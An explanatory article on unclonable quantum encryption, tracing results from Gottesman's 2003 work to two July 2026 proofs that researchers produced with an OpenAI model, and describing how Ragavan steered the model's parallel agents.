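# Two AI-assisted proofs of the same quantum encryption problem, July 2026

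## What was proved: encryption that cannot be usefully copied

On 23 July 2026, two papers proving the same theorem in quantum cryptography reached the preprint server arXiv three hours and 18 minutes apart. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles submitted theirs at 10:35 in the morning, Pacific time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), submitted his in the early afternoon. Neither side knew of the other. All three used the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and credit it with the core ideas, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. UCSB's own account, *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, also treats the two results as one.

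The theorem concerns unclonable encryption, in which a sender turns an ordinary message into a quantum state. An attacker who intercepts that state before learning the key should be unable to split it into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. This is impossible with ordinary data, because anyone can copy a ciphertext made of bits and wait for the key. Earlier quantum schemes came close, but each had some drawback. Ananth, Sahai and Ragavan proved that a fast scheme with strong security exists, and their proofs don't rely on any unproved assumption.

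### Qubits, measurement and the no-cloning theorem

A bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, the qubit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Nobody can determine α and β from a single qubit. The standard measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|² (Watrous, 2025, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*). It leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so measuring again gives no more information about α and β.

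The standard measurement cannot distinguish the plus state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 from the minus state |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, since it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability for both. If one first applies the Hadamard operation, which turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩, the same measurement identifies the original state with certainty. Someone who knows which measurement to make can therefore read a bit stored in this way, but making the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the bit.

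The no-cloning theorem says that no machine can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ (two qubits, both in state 0) and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so their effect on a sum follows from their effect on its terms. Given |+⟩, which is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine must therefore produce (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. But two copies of |+⟩ would be ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩), which is a different state, so a machine that correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ can't copy |+⟩.

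The theorem is narrower than it sounds, as Watrous points out. It applies to states about which the copier knows nothing; a simple circuit perfectly copies a qubit that is sure to be in state |0⟩ or |1⟩. It also rules out only perfect copies, and imperfect ones can be rather good. According to the review *Optical Quantum Cloning*, the best machine for making two equally good copies of an unknown qubit reaches a fidelity of 5/6, meaning that each copy has a 5/6 probability of passing a test for being in the original state.

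### Why no-cloning is not enough

In a scheme that uses a single qubit, Alice, the sender, tosses a coin to choose between two encodings. The first represents 0 and 1 as |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the second represents them as |+⟩ and |−⟩. Before encoding her bit, she adds a random bit to it so that the qubit alone reveals nothing about her bit. The key consists of the coin toss and the random bit. The no-cloning theorem applies to these four states, so an attacker without the key cannot copy the qubit.

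The attacker can instead measure the qubit in a direction halfway between the two encodings. Whichever encoding Alice used, the result matches the encoded bit with probability cos²(π/8), about 85%. The result is an ordinary bit, so the attacker can give a copy to each of two accomplices. When the key is revealed, each of them uses it to remove Alice's random bit, and both end up with the message in about 85% of cases, well above the 50% that guessing would give. *Uncloneable Quantum Encryption via Oracles* (Broadbent and Lord, 2019) uses an earlier theorem about quantum correlations to show that no attack on this scheme does better.

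So a security proof has to exclude much more than copying. The two parts that an attacker produces need not resemble the ciphertext or each other, as long as they retain what matters about the ciphertext. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), the paper in which the three later merged their results, calls no-cloning "merely a hope" for this reason.

### The security game

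Cryptographers usually express a security goal as a game and prove a bound on the attackers' chance of winning. The game for unclonable encryption of one bit runs as follows.

1. Alice, the only honest player, draws a secret key and a bit at random.
2. She encrypts the bit under the key and gives the resulting quantum state to an attacker, the cloner.
3. The cloner, who does not have the key, does anything to the state that quantum mechanics allows, and ends with two parts. One part goes to Bob and the other to Charlie, who are also attackers. From this point on Bob and Charlie cannot communicate.
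4. Alice reveals the key to both of them.
5. Bob and Charlie each name a bit. The attackers win only if both name Alice's bit.

This game differs from ordinary secrecy because the key is revealed. A classical one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message, hides the message perfectly from anyone without the key. It fails completely in this game because the cloner can give Bob and Charlie each a copy of the ciphertext, and both can decrypt it with the key. The game must also require both of them to be right. If Bob alone had to be right, the cloner could give him the whole ciphertext, and he could decrypt it as a legitimate recipient would. A scheme that prevented this would be useless because legitimate recipients couldn't read their messages either.

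The three attackers may plan everything beforehand, and the parts that Bob and Charlie receive may be entangled. Measurements on entangled parts can show correlations that no pair of classical records could produce. This makes Bob and Charlie's joint behaviour much harder to analyse, although entanglement does not let them send each other messages.

No scheme can keep the attackers' probability of winning below 1/2. Bob and Charlie can agree on a bit in advance, ignore the ciphertext, and win whenever Alice draws that bit. Or the cloner can forward the whole ciphertext to Bob, who decrypts it correctly, while Charlie guesses. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) describes a variation in which the cloner tosses a coin to decide who gets the ciphertext. Each receiver is then right three quarters of the time, because he is always right when he has the ciphertext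 and right half the time when he does not, but the pair still wins only half the time.

| Strategy | Bob is right | Charlie is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a bit in advance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Forward the ciphertext to Bob, Charlie guesses | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin for who gets the ciphertext, the other guesses | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Bob always names 0, Charlie always names 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

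The individual success rates in the table are a poor guide to the joint rate. With the coin toss, Bob and Charlie each do well separately, but their errors never fall in the same round, so the joint failure rate is the sum of their individual failure rates. A proof therefore has to bound the probability that both are right directly, and this takes much of the work. The attackers' *advantage* is the amount by which their winning probability exceeds 1/2, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

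### Recovering a message and guessing a bit

Broadbent and Lord, who set out the modern framework, defined two notions of security for messages of any length.

*Search security* is about recovering a whole message. Alice encrypts a random string of n bits, and the attackers win if Bob and Charlie both name all n of them. Guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the better the scheme, the less the attackers can improve on that. The qubit scheme above, applied separately to each bit, does reasonably well. The attackers' best winning probability is about 0.854ⁿ, which is far above the ideal of 1/2ⁿ but comes to roughly one in eight million for a 100-bit message.

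*Unclonable indistinguishability* is about a single bit of information. The attackers choose two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and Bob and Charlie must both say which. If the messages are the single bits 0 and 1, this is the game described above. The bit-by-bit scheme fails this test for messages of two or more bits. The attackers choose all zeros and all ones as the messages, and the cloner gives half the qubits to Bob and half to Charlie. Once the key is revealed, each can read his half with certainty and tell which message was encrypted, so they always win. Search security does not prevent this attack, because neither could recover a whole unknown message from his half.

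The two games are the same for a one-bit message, which makes the difficulty easier to see. A long message gives the attackers many chances to fail, so even a leaky scheme can push their chance of joint success towards zero. A single bit gives them only one, so the scheme must ensure that two receivers who both have the key can jointly do almost no better than guessing.

Unclonable indistinguishability also implies ordinary secrecy. If an eavesdropper could guess the encrypted bit without the key, she could give her guess to both Bob and Charlie, and they would win the game as often as she guessed right.

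### What counts as a solution

"Almost exactly" means that the attackers' advantage is *negligible*, so it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, a number that users can raise to get more security. From here on, that parameter is n, the number of qubits in the ciphertext, whereas in the search game n was the number of bits in the message. An advantage of 1/√n is not negligible. It is still 10% at 100 qubits, and reducing it to one in a million takes a trillion qubits. Ananth, Sahai and Ragavan proved that the attackers win with probability at most ½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1)), so the bound on their advantage shrinks exponentially with n. It is below one in 2,000 with 20 qubits and below one in a million with 38.

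The scheme must also be *efficient*, meaning that encryption and decryption take time polynomial in n. Otherwise a negligible advantage may be of little practical use, because users cannot run the scheme at the sizes where it becomes secure. *The uncloneable bit exists* (Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf, 2026) had achieved a negligible advantage four months earlier, but with a scheme whose encryption and decryption take exponential time.

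Proofs also differ in what they assume. Some use an idealized model, in which all parties have access to a device that does not exist in reality. This device is usually a random oracle, a function with a truly random output for every input, which everyone can query but nobody can write down. A real system has to replace the oracle with an actual hash function, and the proof does not cover that replacement. A proof in the *plain model* uses no such device.

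*Computational* security holds only against efficient attackers, and proofs of it normally assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. *Information-theoretic* security holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. The July result establishes information-theoretic security in the plain model. Only quantum mechanics and the rules of the game constrain the attackers. Under those rules, the cloner acts before the key is revealed, and Bob and Charlie cannot talk afterwards.

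### Pauli operators

The new scheme and its proof rely on Pauli operators, a small family of measurements. One qubit has four, written I, X, Y and Z. The operator I does nothing, X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and Z leaves |0⟩ alone and turns |1⟩ into −|1⟩. Y equals X times Z, up to a constant factor.

Each of X, Y and Z also defines a measurement with two outcomes, +1 and −1. The outcome is certain to be +1 for a state that the operator leaves unchanged, and −1 for a state if the operator only flips its sign. Measuring Z therefore gives +1 on |0⟩ and −1 on |1⟩, which makes it the standard measurement. Measuring X gives +1 on |+⟩ and −1 on |−⟩. The earlier single-qubit scheme hides a bit in the outcome of measuring either Z or X, and the key determines which.

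A Pauli operator on n qubits assigns one of the four letters to each qubit, so there are 4ⁿ of them. One can measure such an operator by measuring each qubit according to its letter and multiplying the outcomes, with I always counting as +1. The result is again +1 or −1, except for the operator with I in every position, which always gives +1 and so cannot carry a bit.

The order in which one applies two Pauli operators can matter. Applying Z and then X to a qubit in state |0⟩ gives |1⟩, while applying X and then Z gives −|1⟩. The same change of sign appears for every starting state, so XZ = −ZX, and X and Z are said to *anticommute*. Operators whose order makes no difference *commute*. Any two Pauli operators do one or the other. Each position where they have different letters, neither of them I, contributes one change of sign, so they commute if the number of such positions is even and anticommute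 if it is odd. For example, X on both of two qubits commutes with Z on both, because the two changes of sign cancel, but X on the first qubit alone anticommutes with Z on both.

A single state can have definite measurement outcomes for two Pauli operators if they commute. If they anticommute, a state with a definite outcome for one makes both outcomes of the other equally likely. In the scheme in both papers, the key specifies one of the 4ⁿ − 1 usable Pauli operators, and the bit determines its outcome. The cloner has to act without knowing which operator the key specifies. Each usable operator commutes with half of all 4ⁿ Pauli operators and anticommutes with the other half, and Ragavan's proof uses this balance.

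### Possible uses, and what the result covers

Broadbent and Lord give two applications, one of which is quantum money. A bank encrypts a random message, prints a serial number beside the quantum ciphertext, and keeps the key and the message. To check a banknote, the bank uses the serial number to look up the key, decrypts the ciphertext, and compares the result with the original message. A forger who made two notes that both pass would have split one ciphertext into two useful parts. The message must be long because a forger could guess a one-bit message.

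The other application concerns eavesdroppers who store what they intercept in the hope of learning the key later. An eavesdropper without a quantum memory has to measure the ciphertext at once, which leaves her with a classical record. She could give copies of that record to Bob and Charlie. If the record and the key together revealed the message, Bob and Charlie would win the game. A secure scheme rules this out, so the message stays hidden from her even if the key leaks years later.

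Bhattacharyya and colleagues list more ambitious constructions that start from an unclonable bit, including software that users can run but not duplicate, and proofs that a recipient has deleted data. Most of these also need other ingredients. Ananth and colleagues show that their result removes one assumption from an existing method of copy-protecting certain programs, but the method still assumes a strong form of quantum obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. The new scheme encrypts and decrypts one qubit at a time, which is within reach of present equipment, but the recipient must keep the qubits intact until the key arrives, and Broadbent and Lord named quantum storage as a major challenge.

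The July theorem covers one bit and one use of each key. Each bit Alice sends needs a fresh 2n-bit key and an n-qubit ciphertext. She cannot protect a longer message by encrypting it bit by bit, because the cloner could again send half of the ciphertexts to Bob and half to Charlie, and each would learn enough to tell two very different messages apart. She also cannot safely reuse a key. If she encrypted the same bit twice, the cloner could give one ciphertext to each receiver. Even if the bits differed, an attacker with unlimited computing power who collected enough ciphertexts could work out the key. Ragavan's paper extends the scheme to long messages and repeated use of a key, but only against efficient attackers and with an added computational assumption.

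## What had been tried from 2003 to early July 2026

The problem grew out of a weaker one that Daniel Gottesman of the Perimeter Institute in Canada solved in 2003. In *Uncloneable Encryption*, he encoded ordinary messages in quantum states so that the receiver could detect an eavesdropper who had copied the ciphertext, hoping to get the key later. Either the eavesdropper learns almost nothing, even once she has the key, or the receiver very probably detects her.

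This protection depends on an honest receiver who gets the state and checks it. An eavesdropper who keeps the ciphertext is detected, but she can still read the message when the key leaks, and nothing stops her from splitting the ciphertext between two accomplices. Gottesman ended by asking whether an eavesdropper could make two states that were both useful to someone with the key. Broadbent and Lord took up that question 16 years later, renaming Gottesman's property tamper-evident encryption and using the old name for the stronger goal.

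In Broadbent and Lord's bit-by-bit scheme, Bob and Charlie can both recover an n-bit message with probability (cos²(π/8))ⁿ. For a 20-bit message, that is about one attempt in 24, compared with about one in a million for blind guessing. To get closer to the ideal, Broadbent and Lord had Alice encode a random string r in the qubits instead of the message. She adds the message to f(r), where f is a random-looking function chosen by the key, and sends the sum along with the qubits. Recovering the message then requires all of r. If f is a random oracle, Bob and Charlie both recover the message with probability at most 9/2ⁿ plus a negligible term, or about one in 117,000 for n = 20.

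The factor of 9 matters little for long messages, but for a single bit the bound is 9/2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Broadbent and Lord proved unclonable indistinguishability for the oracle scheme, but only for short messages and only if Bob and Charlie share no entanglement. They listed the unrestricted case as an open question.

### Limits on deterministic encryption, and ways around the problem

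The factor of 9 comes from a lemma about two separated parties who query the same random function. Majenz, Schaffner and Tahmasbi showed in *Limitations on Uncloneable Encryption and Simultaneous One-Way-to-Hiding* (2021) that no proof can reduce the factor below 9/8. For a one-bit message, even the best possible version of the lemma would therefore only limit the attackers' winning probability to 9/16.

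They also found an attack that wins with probability at least 9/16 against every deterministic scheme, where the key and the message determine a single quantum state. The attack is a quantum version of tossing a coin to decide who gets the ciphertext. The cloner puts the ciphertext into a superposition of being with Bob and being with Charlie, and whoever lacks it holds a blank state. After learning the key, Bob and Charlie make the same measurement, which slightly mixes up the blank state with the encryption of 0. Both are right with probability 3/8 if the bit is 0 and 3/4 if it is 1, which averages to 9/16. The 3/8 depends on interference between the two branches of the superposition. With an ordinary coin toss it would be 3/16, and Bob and Charlie would do worse than by guessing.

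Alice can weaken this attack by choosing each ciphertext at random from many states that all decrypt to the same bit. If she chooses among M perfectly distinguishable states with equal probability, the attackers' guaranteed advantage falls from 1/16 to 1/(16M). A negligible advantage therefore requires M to grow faster than any polynomial. Ananth, Kaleoglu and colleagues also ruled out negligible advantage for deterministic encryption in *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More* (2022).

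The same 2022 paper gave a scheme that achieves unclonable indistinguishability against entangled attackers in the random oracle model, and a 2023 paper on "cloning games" by Ananth, Kaleoglu and Liu gave another. In their merged 2026 paper, Ananth and colleagues describe the advantage in both schemes as optimal. A proof without the oracle was still missing.

Other researchers changed the task. *Uncloneable Cryptographic Primitives with Interaction* (Broadbent and Culf, 2023) let the recipient exchange messages with the sender during decryption. Several groups proposed schemes whose security rests on new conjectures about obfuscation. Ananth, Kaleoglu and Yuen did without an oracle, but their scheme's decryption keys are quantum states, which Alice cannot write down, read out over the telephone or back up.

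### Keys that all anticommute

A candidate with classical keys and no oracle came in October 2024 from Botteron, Broadbent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption*. Their starting point was the single-qubit scheme, whose two possible measurements, X and Z, anticommute. They extended it to a larger set of Pauli operators in which every pair anticommutes. With three qubits there are seven:

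YII, ZII, XYI, XZI, XXY, XXZ, XXX

Any two of these have different non-I letters in exactly one position, so multiplying them in the opposite order flips the sign of the product. The same pattern gives 2n + 1 operators on n qubits, though the scheme uses only 2n of them when n is even.

To encrypt a bit, Alice picks one of the K operators at random as the key, then prepares a random state for which measuring that operator always gives +1 if the bit is 0, or −1 if it is 1. The recipient measures the operator to read the bit. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinguishable states for each key and bit, so the attack on deterministic encryption gains almost nothing when n is large.

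The cloner has a better attack, which extends the "halfway" measurement on a single qubit by adding up all K operators and dividing by √K. This scaled sum squares to the identity, because the operators anticommute and the cross terms cancel. It is therefore a measurement with outcomes +1 and −1, and it is equally close to every key. The cloner can send the outcome to both Bob and Charlie. The outcome matches Alice's bit with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√K), whichever key she chose. This probability is the familiar 85% for K = 2 and about 69% for the seven keys above.

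Botteron and colleagues conjectured that no attack does better, so that the attackers' advantage is exactly 1/(2√K). If the bits of Alice, Bob and Charlie are written as a, b and c, each equal to +1 or −1, then (1 + ab + ac + bc)/4 equals 1 when all three agree and 0 otherwise, so its average is the attackers' winning probability. Each of the three products can average 1 in some strategy, so bounding them separately gives only the trivial bound of 1 on the winning probability. A proof of the conjecture must show that the sum of the three averages is at most 1 + 2/√K.

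For K up to 7, the team proved this by writing the difference between the conjectured maximum and the attackers' score as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The argument fails from K = 8, where one coefficient in the formula turns negative, although a different sum of squares might still work. For larger K they used the NPA hierarchy, a standard sequence of computer calculations in which each level gives a tighter upper bound on what entangled players can achieve. The second level confirmed the conjecture numerically up to K = 17, and a direct search for attacks at K = 18 found none that violated it. The first level can be solved by hand and shows that the attackers' winning probability is at most 5/8 in the limit of large K. The team also proved the conjecture for every K when the attackers' shared state leaves Alice's part unentangled with theirs, so the difficulty lay in entanglement,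 as it had in the work of Broadbent and Lord.

Even a full proof would not have given negligible advantage, because the scheme has too few keys. The cloner can guess the key, measure that operator, and tell Bob and Charlie the outcome. If the guess is right, which happens with probability 1/K, they always win. Otherwise they win half the time by naming a bit agreed in advance. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi note in *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026) that their advantage is therefore at least 1/(2K). At most 2n + 1 Pauli operators on n qubits can all anticommute with one another, so this advantage shrinks only like 1/n. The halfway measurement gives a larger advantage, about 3.5% for 100 qubits.

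The team knew this and aimed only for *weak* security, which requires the advantage to tend to zero, however slowly. They left *strong* security, where the advantage must be negligible, as an open question. The journal *Quantum* published *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption* on 8 July 2026, 15 days before the two proofs appeared.

### Random bases

*Uncloneable Encryption from Decoupling* (Bhattacharyya and Culf, 2025) gave the first proof of weak security for every n. It used a different scheme, Haar-measure encryption, which Majenz and colleagues had introduced. An n-qubit system has d = 2ⁿ dimensions, and a basis is a set of d perfectly distinguishable states. Alice's key is a basis chosen uniformly at random from all possible ones (mathematicians call this uniform distribution the Haar measure). To encrypt 0, she sends a random state from the first half of the basis, and to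 encrypt 1, she sends one from the second half.

The proof replaces the encryption game with one about entanglement. Bob and Charlie prepare a state with three parts, keep one each, and give the third to Alice. She measures it in a random basis, announces the basis, and asks both of them to guess her result. Any attack on the encryption scheme gives a strategy that wins this game equally often, so an upper bound on the chance of winning the game also applies to the attack. The *monogamy* of entanglement limits how often they can win, because a system that is maximally entangled with Bob's cannot be entangled with Charlie's at all.

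Suppose Bob and Charlie win with probability well above 1/2. Bhattacharyya and Culf show that the state Bob and Charlie share with Alice must then be far from any state in which Charlie's part is independent of Alice's. By monogamy of entanglement, it must also be far from any state in which Bob's part is maximally entangled with hers. The decoupling theorem, a known result, then implies that Alice's result is almost independent of Bob's part. Bob can therefore do little better than guess, which contradicts the assumption.

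The resulting bound on the advantage is of order (log n)/n. The scheme can also be efficient, because Alice can draw her basis from a smaller collection, a *unitary design*, that approximates the uniform distribution well enough for the proof. *Nature Physics* published the paper in 2026. It showed that information-theoretic security is possible in the plain model, but an advantage that falls roughly as 1/n is far from negligible.

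### Why the obvious scheme fails

Another approach kept the four states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩, known as BB84 states after the 1984 key-distribution protocol that uses them, but spread one bit over many qubits. Alice picks n random bits whose parity is her message (an even number of ones for 0, an odd number for 1). She encodes each bit in a separate qubit, using the key to choose between the two encodings each time. With 2ⁿ possible keys, guessing the key is not a threat, and neither is the attack on deterministic schemes, because the ciphertexts are well randomized.

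There was also good reason to expect the advantage to shrink quickly as the number of qubits grows. If the cloner makes the halfway measurement on each qubit separately, he gets each bit right 85% of the time, but each wrong bit flips his guess of the parity. With 20 qubits, his advantage in guessing the parity is one in 2,048. Ananth and coauthors conjectured in 2024 that even the best attack has an exponentially small advantage.

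Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2025) disproved this in *The curious case of "XOR repetition" of monogamy-of-entanglement games*. The attackers can win with probability cos²(π/8), about 85%, however many qubits Alice uses.

The two-qubit case shows why. The recipient learns the parity by measuring one of four Pauli operators, ZZ, ZX, XZ or XX, depending on the key. All four commute with YY, since each differs from it in both positions, so the cloner can measure YY first without disturbing the parity. If the outcome is +1, XX always gives the opposite result to ZZ, and XZ always gives the same result as ZX. An outcome of −1 reverses these relations. Either way, the four measurements reduce to two that anticommute, as in the single-qubit scheme, where the halfway measurement works 85% of the time. With more qubits, the cloner measures YY on pairs of qubits until only two effective measurements remain.

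The cloner learns only classical information, which he can copy for Bob and Charlie. The attack works without entanglement between them, so the scheme fails even against an eavesdropper who cannot store quantum states. Exponentially many keys therefore do not make a scheme secure if a cloner can find measurements that commute with all of them.

Coladangelo and colleagues also considered a variant in which the message is the parity of a random subset of the bits, and Alice reveals the subset along with the key. For attackers who do not use entanglement, they proved that the winning probability is at most 1/2 + 0.93ⁿ. The general case remained open, and they reduced it to a concrete conjecture that would have given an information-theoretically secure scheme. (It was settled only after July 2026.)

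### How small the advantage can be

In *Optimal Untelegraphable Encryption and Implications for Uncloneable Encryption* (2025), Broadbent, Culf and Rochette asked how much of the difficulty comes from the quantum parts that Bob and Charlie receive. They studied a restricted game in which the cloner must turn the ciphertext into classical data. For Haar-measure encryption, they proved that the attackers' advantage in this game is at most 1/(2√(d + 1)), which is less than one in 2,000 with 20 qubits. Efficient versions of the scheme satisfy the same bound. This was the kind of security that researchers wanted, but it was proved only against this weaker cloner.

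Attacks in the restricted game also limit security in the full one, since a cloner who may hand out quantum states can choose to hand out classical data. Broadbent and colleagues showed that, for any scheme with d-dimensional ciphertexts, the attackers can win with probability at least 1/2 + Ω(1/√d), where Ω means "at least a constant times" for large d. The best earlier limit, from Majenz and colleagues, was 1/2 + Ω(1/d). With 40 qubits, and ignoring the constants, the new result raises the attackers' minimum advantage from about one in a trillion to about one in a million.

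In terms of qubits, no scheme can have an advantage that shrinks faster than 2^(−n/2). The advantage can still be negligible, but this limit means that the July bound, which is very close to ½ · 2^(−n/2), is the best possible up to a constant factor.

### Negligible advantage, but no efficient scheme

In March 2026 Bhattacharyya and colleagues returned to Haar-measure encryption and proved that the advantage is at most of order d^(−1/8), or 2^(−n/8) for n qubits. Ignoring the constant factor, this bound reaches one in a million at 160 qubits. Bhattacharyya and Culf had used the same scheme a year earlier, so the improvement came entirely from the proof.

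The decoupling argument had applied to one receiver at a time. Such an argument cannot give a strong bound because of what the team calls "devious states", in which Alice's system is maximally entangled with Bob's in one part of the state and with Charlie's in the other. These states, which do not break the scheme, resemble the strategy in which the cloner tosses a coin to decide who gets the ciphertext.

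The new proof treats both receivers together. Because Alice chooses uniformly among all bases, the team could show that some nearly optimal attack treats every basis alike. They then simplified Bob's and Charlie's measurements to depend on Alice's basis only through low-degree polynomials. Finally, they showed that generalized devious states approximate every attack state with this symmetry, which reduced the problem to a case they could bound directly.

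This showed that strong security is possible in the plain model, though less efficiently. Unlike the earlier proof, the new one does not allow Alice to replace the uniformly random basis with one from a smaller collection.

In the same month, *Unclonable Encryption in the Haar Random Oracle Model* (Bartusek and Goldin, 2026) presented a scheme with reusable keys and messages of any length. The scheme assumes that all parties can query an idealized device that applies one fixed, uniformly random quantum operation, as well as variants such as its inverse. Reusable keys require computational assumptions, and this result was the first evidence that those assumptions could be weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of ordinary cryptography. Like the earlier oracle schemes, this one had no security proof in the plain model.

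### The position at the start of July 2026

The table gives the attackers' advantage in the game for one encrypted bit.

| Scheme | Model | Key | Efficient | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and Lord, single qubit | Plain | Classical | Yes | About 0.35 |
| Broadbent and Lord, with oracle | Random oracle | Classical | Yes | Negligible, but only against unentangled attackers |
| Ananth, Kaleoglu and colleagues (2022, 2023) | Random oracle | Classical | Yes | Negligible |
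| Ananth, Kaleoglu and Yuen | Plain | Quantum | Yes | Negligible |
| Botteron and colleagues | Plain | Classical, at most 2n + 1 choices | Yes | 1/(2√K), proved only for K ≤ 7 |
| Bhattacharyya and Culf | Plain | Classical | Yes | Order (log n)/n |
| Parity of BB84 states | Plain | Classical, 2ⁿ choices | Yes | About 0.35 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Plain | Classical description of a random basis | No | Order 2^(−n/8) |
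| Bartusek and Goldin | Haar random oracle | Classical | Yes | Negligible |

The open problem was to find a scheme for encrypting one bit with a classical key and efficient encryption and decryption, and to prove in the plain model that the attackers' advantage is negligible. According to Ananth and colleagues, nobody had done this, even with a computational assumption. The known limits did not rule out such a scheme, but they required highly random ciphertexts and a number of keys that grew faster than any polynomial. Pauli operators remained promising because they are easy to measure, but a scheme built on them needed far more keys than an anticommuting set allows, and it had to avoid the weakness that made the parity of BB84 states insecure.

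## July 2026: how each team used the same model

By mid-July 2026, a speaker at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley had presented this open problem in a talk, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to paying customers. Ragavan gave the model the problem and guided it manually over several rounds. Ananth and Sahai ran the same model using ideas from a *harness*, the software and prompts that make a model propose, criticize and revise solutions over a long run.

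### GPT-5.6 Sol and its ultra setting

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI gave a limited group of users access on 26 June, as it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and began the general release on 9 July.

"Sol Ultra" is Sol on its highest setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the general release, ultra runs several agents in parallel on one task, four by default. Each agent is a running instance of the model, and a root agent starts the others and combines their results. Ultra uses more tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's work) than a single agent does, but it gets better results on demanding tasks and finishes them sooner.

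Ultra scored only two or three percentage points higher than Sol on its own on the three benchmarks where OpenAI compared them. In command-line work, for example, it reached 91.9% against 88.8%. OpenAI gave no ultra score for mathematics, but Sol without ultra solved 83% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with checkable answers, compared with 72.5% for the earlier GPT-5.5. An open problem differs from a benchmark question because nobody knows which approach will work, and parallel agents can at least try several.

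OpenAI timed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to the model's public release, as Scientific American reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture states that if removing any single link would never cut one part of a network off from another, the network has a collection of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. OpenAI ran Sol Ultra with 64 subagents for just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Johannes Carmesin confirmed that the proof is correct in *The cycle double cover theorem*. OpenAI also published the full prompt, which Ananth and Sahai drew on two weeks later.

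### From the talk to the submissions

Scientific American reports that Ragavan and Sahai heard the talk at the Simons Institute. UCSB writes that both teams heard it, which would include Ananth, though neither account names Ananth as an attendee. The accounts may differ only in wording, since a team can be said to have heard a talk if one member was there. Neither account names the speaker, and Scientific American discloses only that the speaker then belonged to the same laboratory as its reporter, Peter Hall.

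Trying the newest model was an obvious next step for people who already knew the problem. Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, researchers now first check whether GPT can solve it.

Ragavan told the magazine that it was "like two weeks and a day since this idea even formed." He must have said this between 23 July, when he learned of the other paper, and 31 July, when the article appeared. So his idea formed between 8 and 16 July, about when OpenAI opened the model to the public.

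Ananth and Sahai have given no starting date. OpenAI's prompt is dated 9 July, and Ananth and colleagues list 22 July, one day before the submissions, as the day they consulted it, though that may only be when they compiled their references. Any work they did with the prompt for the submissions took place within the two weeks after its date.

Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper on the morning of 23 July, and Ragavan's followed at 1:53 p.m. Pacific time. Ragavan had sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student at UCSB. Lin couldn't look at it right away because he was in a meeting with his adviser, Ananth, where he heard about another proof of the same result. He wrote back to Ragavan, "We are definitely living in strange times," and put the researchers in touch before either paper was public.

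UCSB places the meeting and the arrival of Ragavan's draft in the same afternoon, so Ananth and Sahai had already submitted by then. Neither account gives the hour of Lin's reply, and it is unclear whether Ragavan had submitted before he read it. This matters little for the proof itself, because he had finished it before he wrote to Lin. (On the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a second preprint server, the order is reversed: Ragavan's paper arrived on 23 July and Ananth and Sahai's on 24 July.)

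### Ragavan: steering by hand

Ragavan, a third-year doctoral student, had worked on unclonable encryption with Alexander Poremba and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who had introduced him to the subject. He had tried and failed to solve this problem a couple of years before the talk, so he was surprised to hear that it was still open. He had also begun to experiment with AI in his research.

Ragavan ran Sol Ultra in two-hour stretches, checking the agents' output after each one and redirecting them if necessary. According to the statement on AI use in his paper, he began by asking the agents to brainstorm and pursue a range of approaches, and they eventually settled on the Pauli scheme. The choice of scheme thus came from the model, although Ragavan decided how broadly it should search and judged the results.

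In the first few rounds, the agents could prove only that the attackers win with probability at most c plus a term that vanishes as the number of qubits grows, for some constant c above 1/2. The agents lowered c a little from round to round, but such bounds do not even give weak security, which Bhattacharyya and Culf had already proved for another scheme.

Most of these early bounds came from sums of squares and the NPA hierarchy, the method Botteron and colleagues had used on their smaller set of keys. So the agents had picked the standard method and run into much the same difficulty as earlier researchers.

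Ragavan then pushed the agents to look for a proof using simple *spectral* bounds, and gave them feedback on their progress. The attackers' winning probability is the average value of a certain operator in the quantum state they share with Alice. This probability cannot exceed the operator's largest eigenvalue, the highest average that any state can give. A spectral bound limits this eigenvalue, often using general facts about the size of matrices instead of a sum of squares.

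The agents found a complete solution in the sixth round. If each round was one of the two-hour stretches, the system ran for about 12 hours, but neither Ragavan nor Scientific American confirms that a round was a two-hour stretch.

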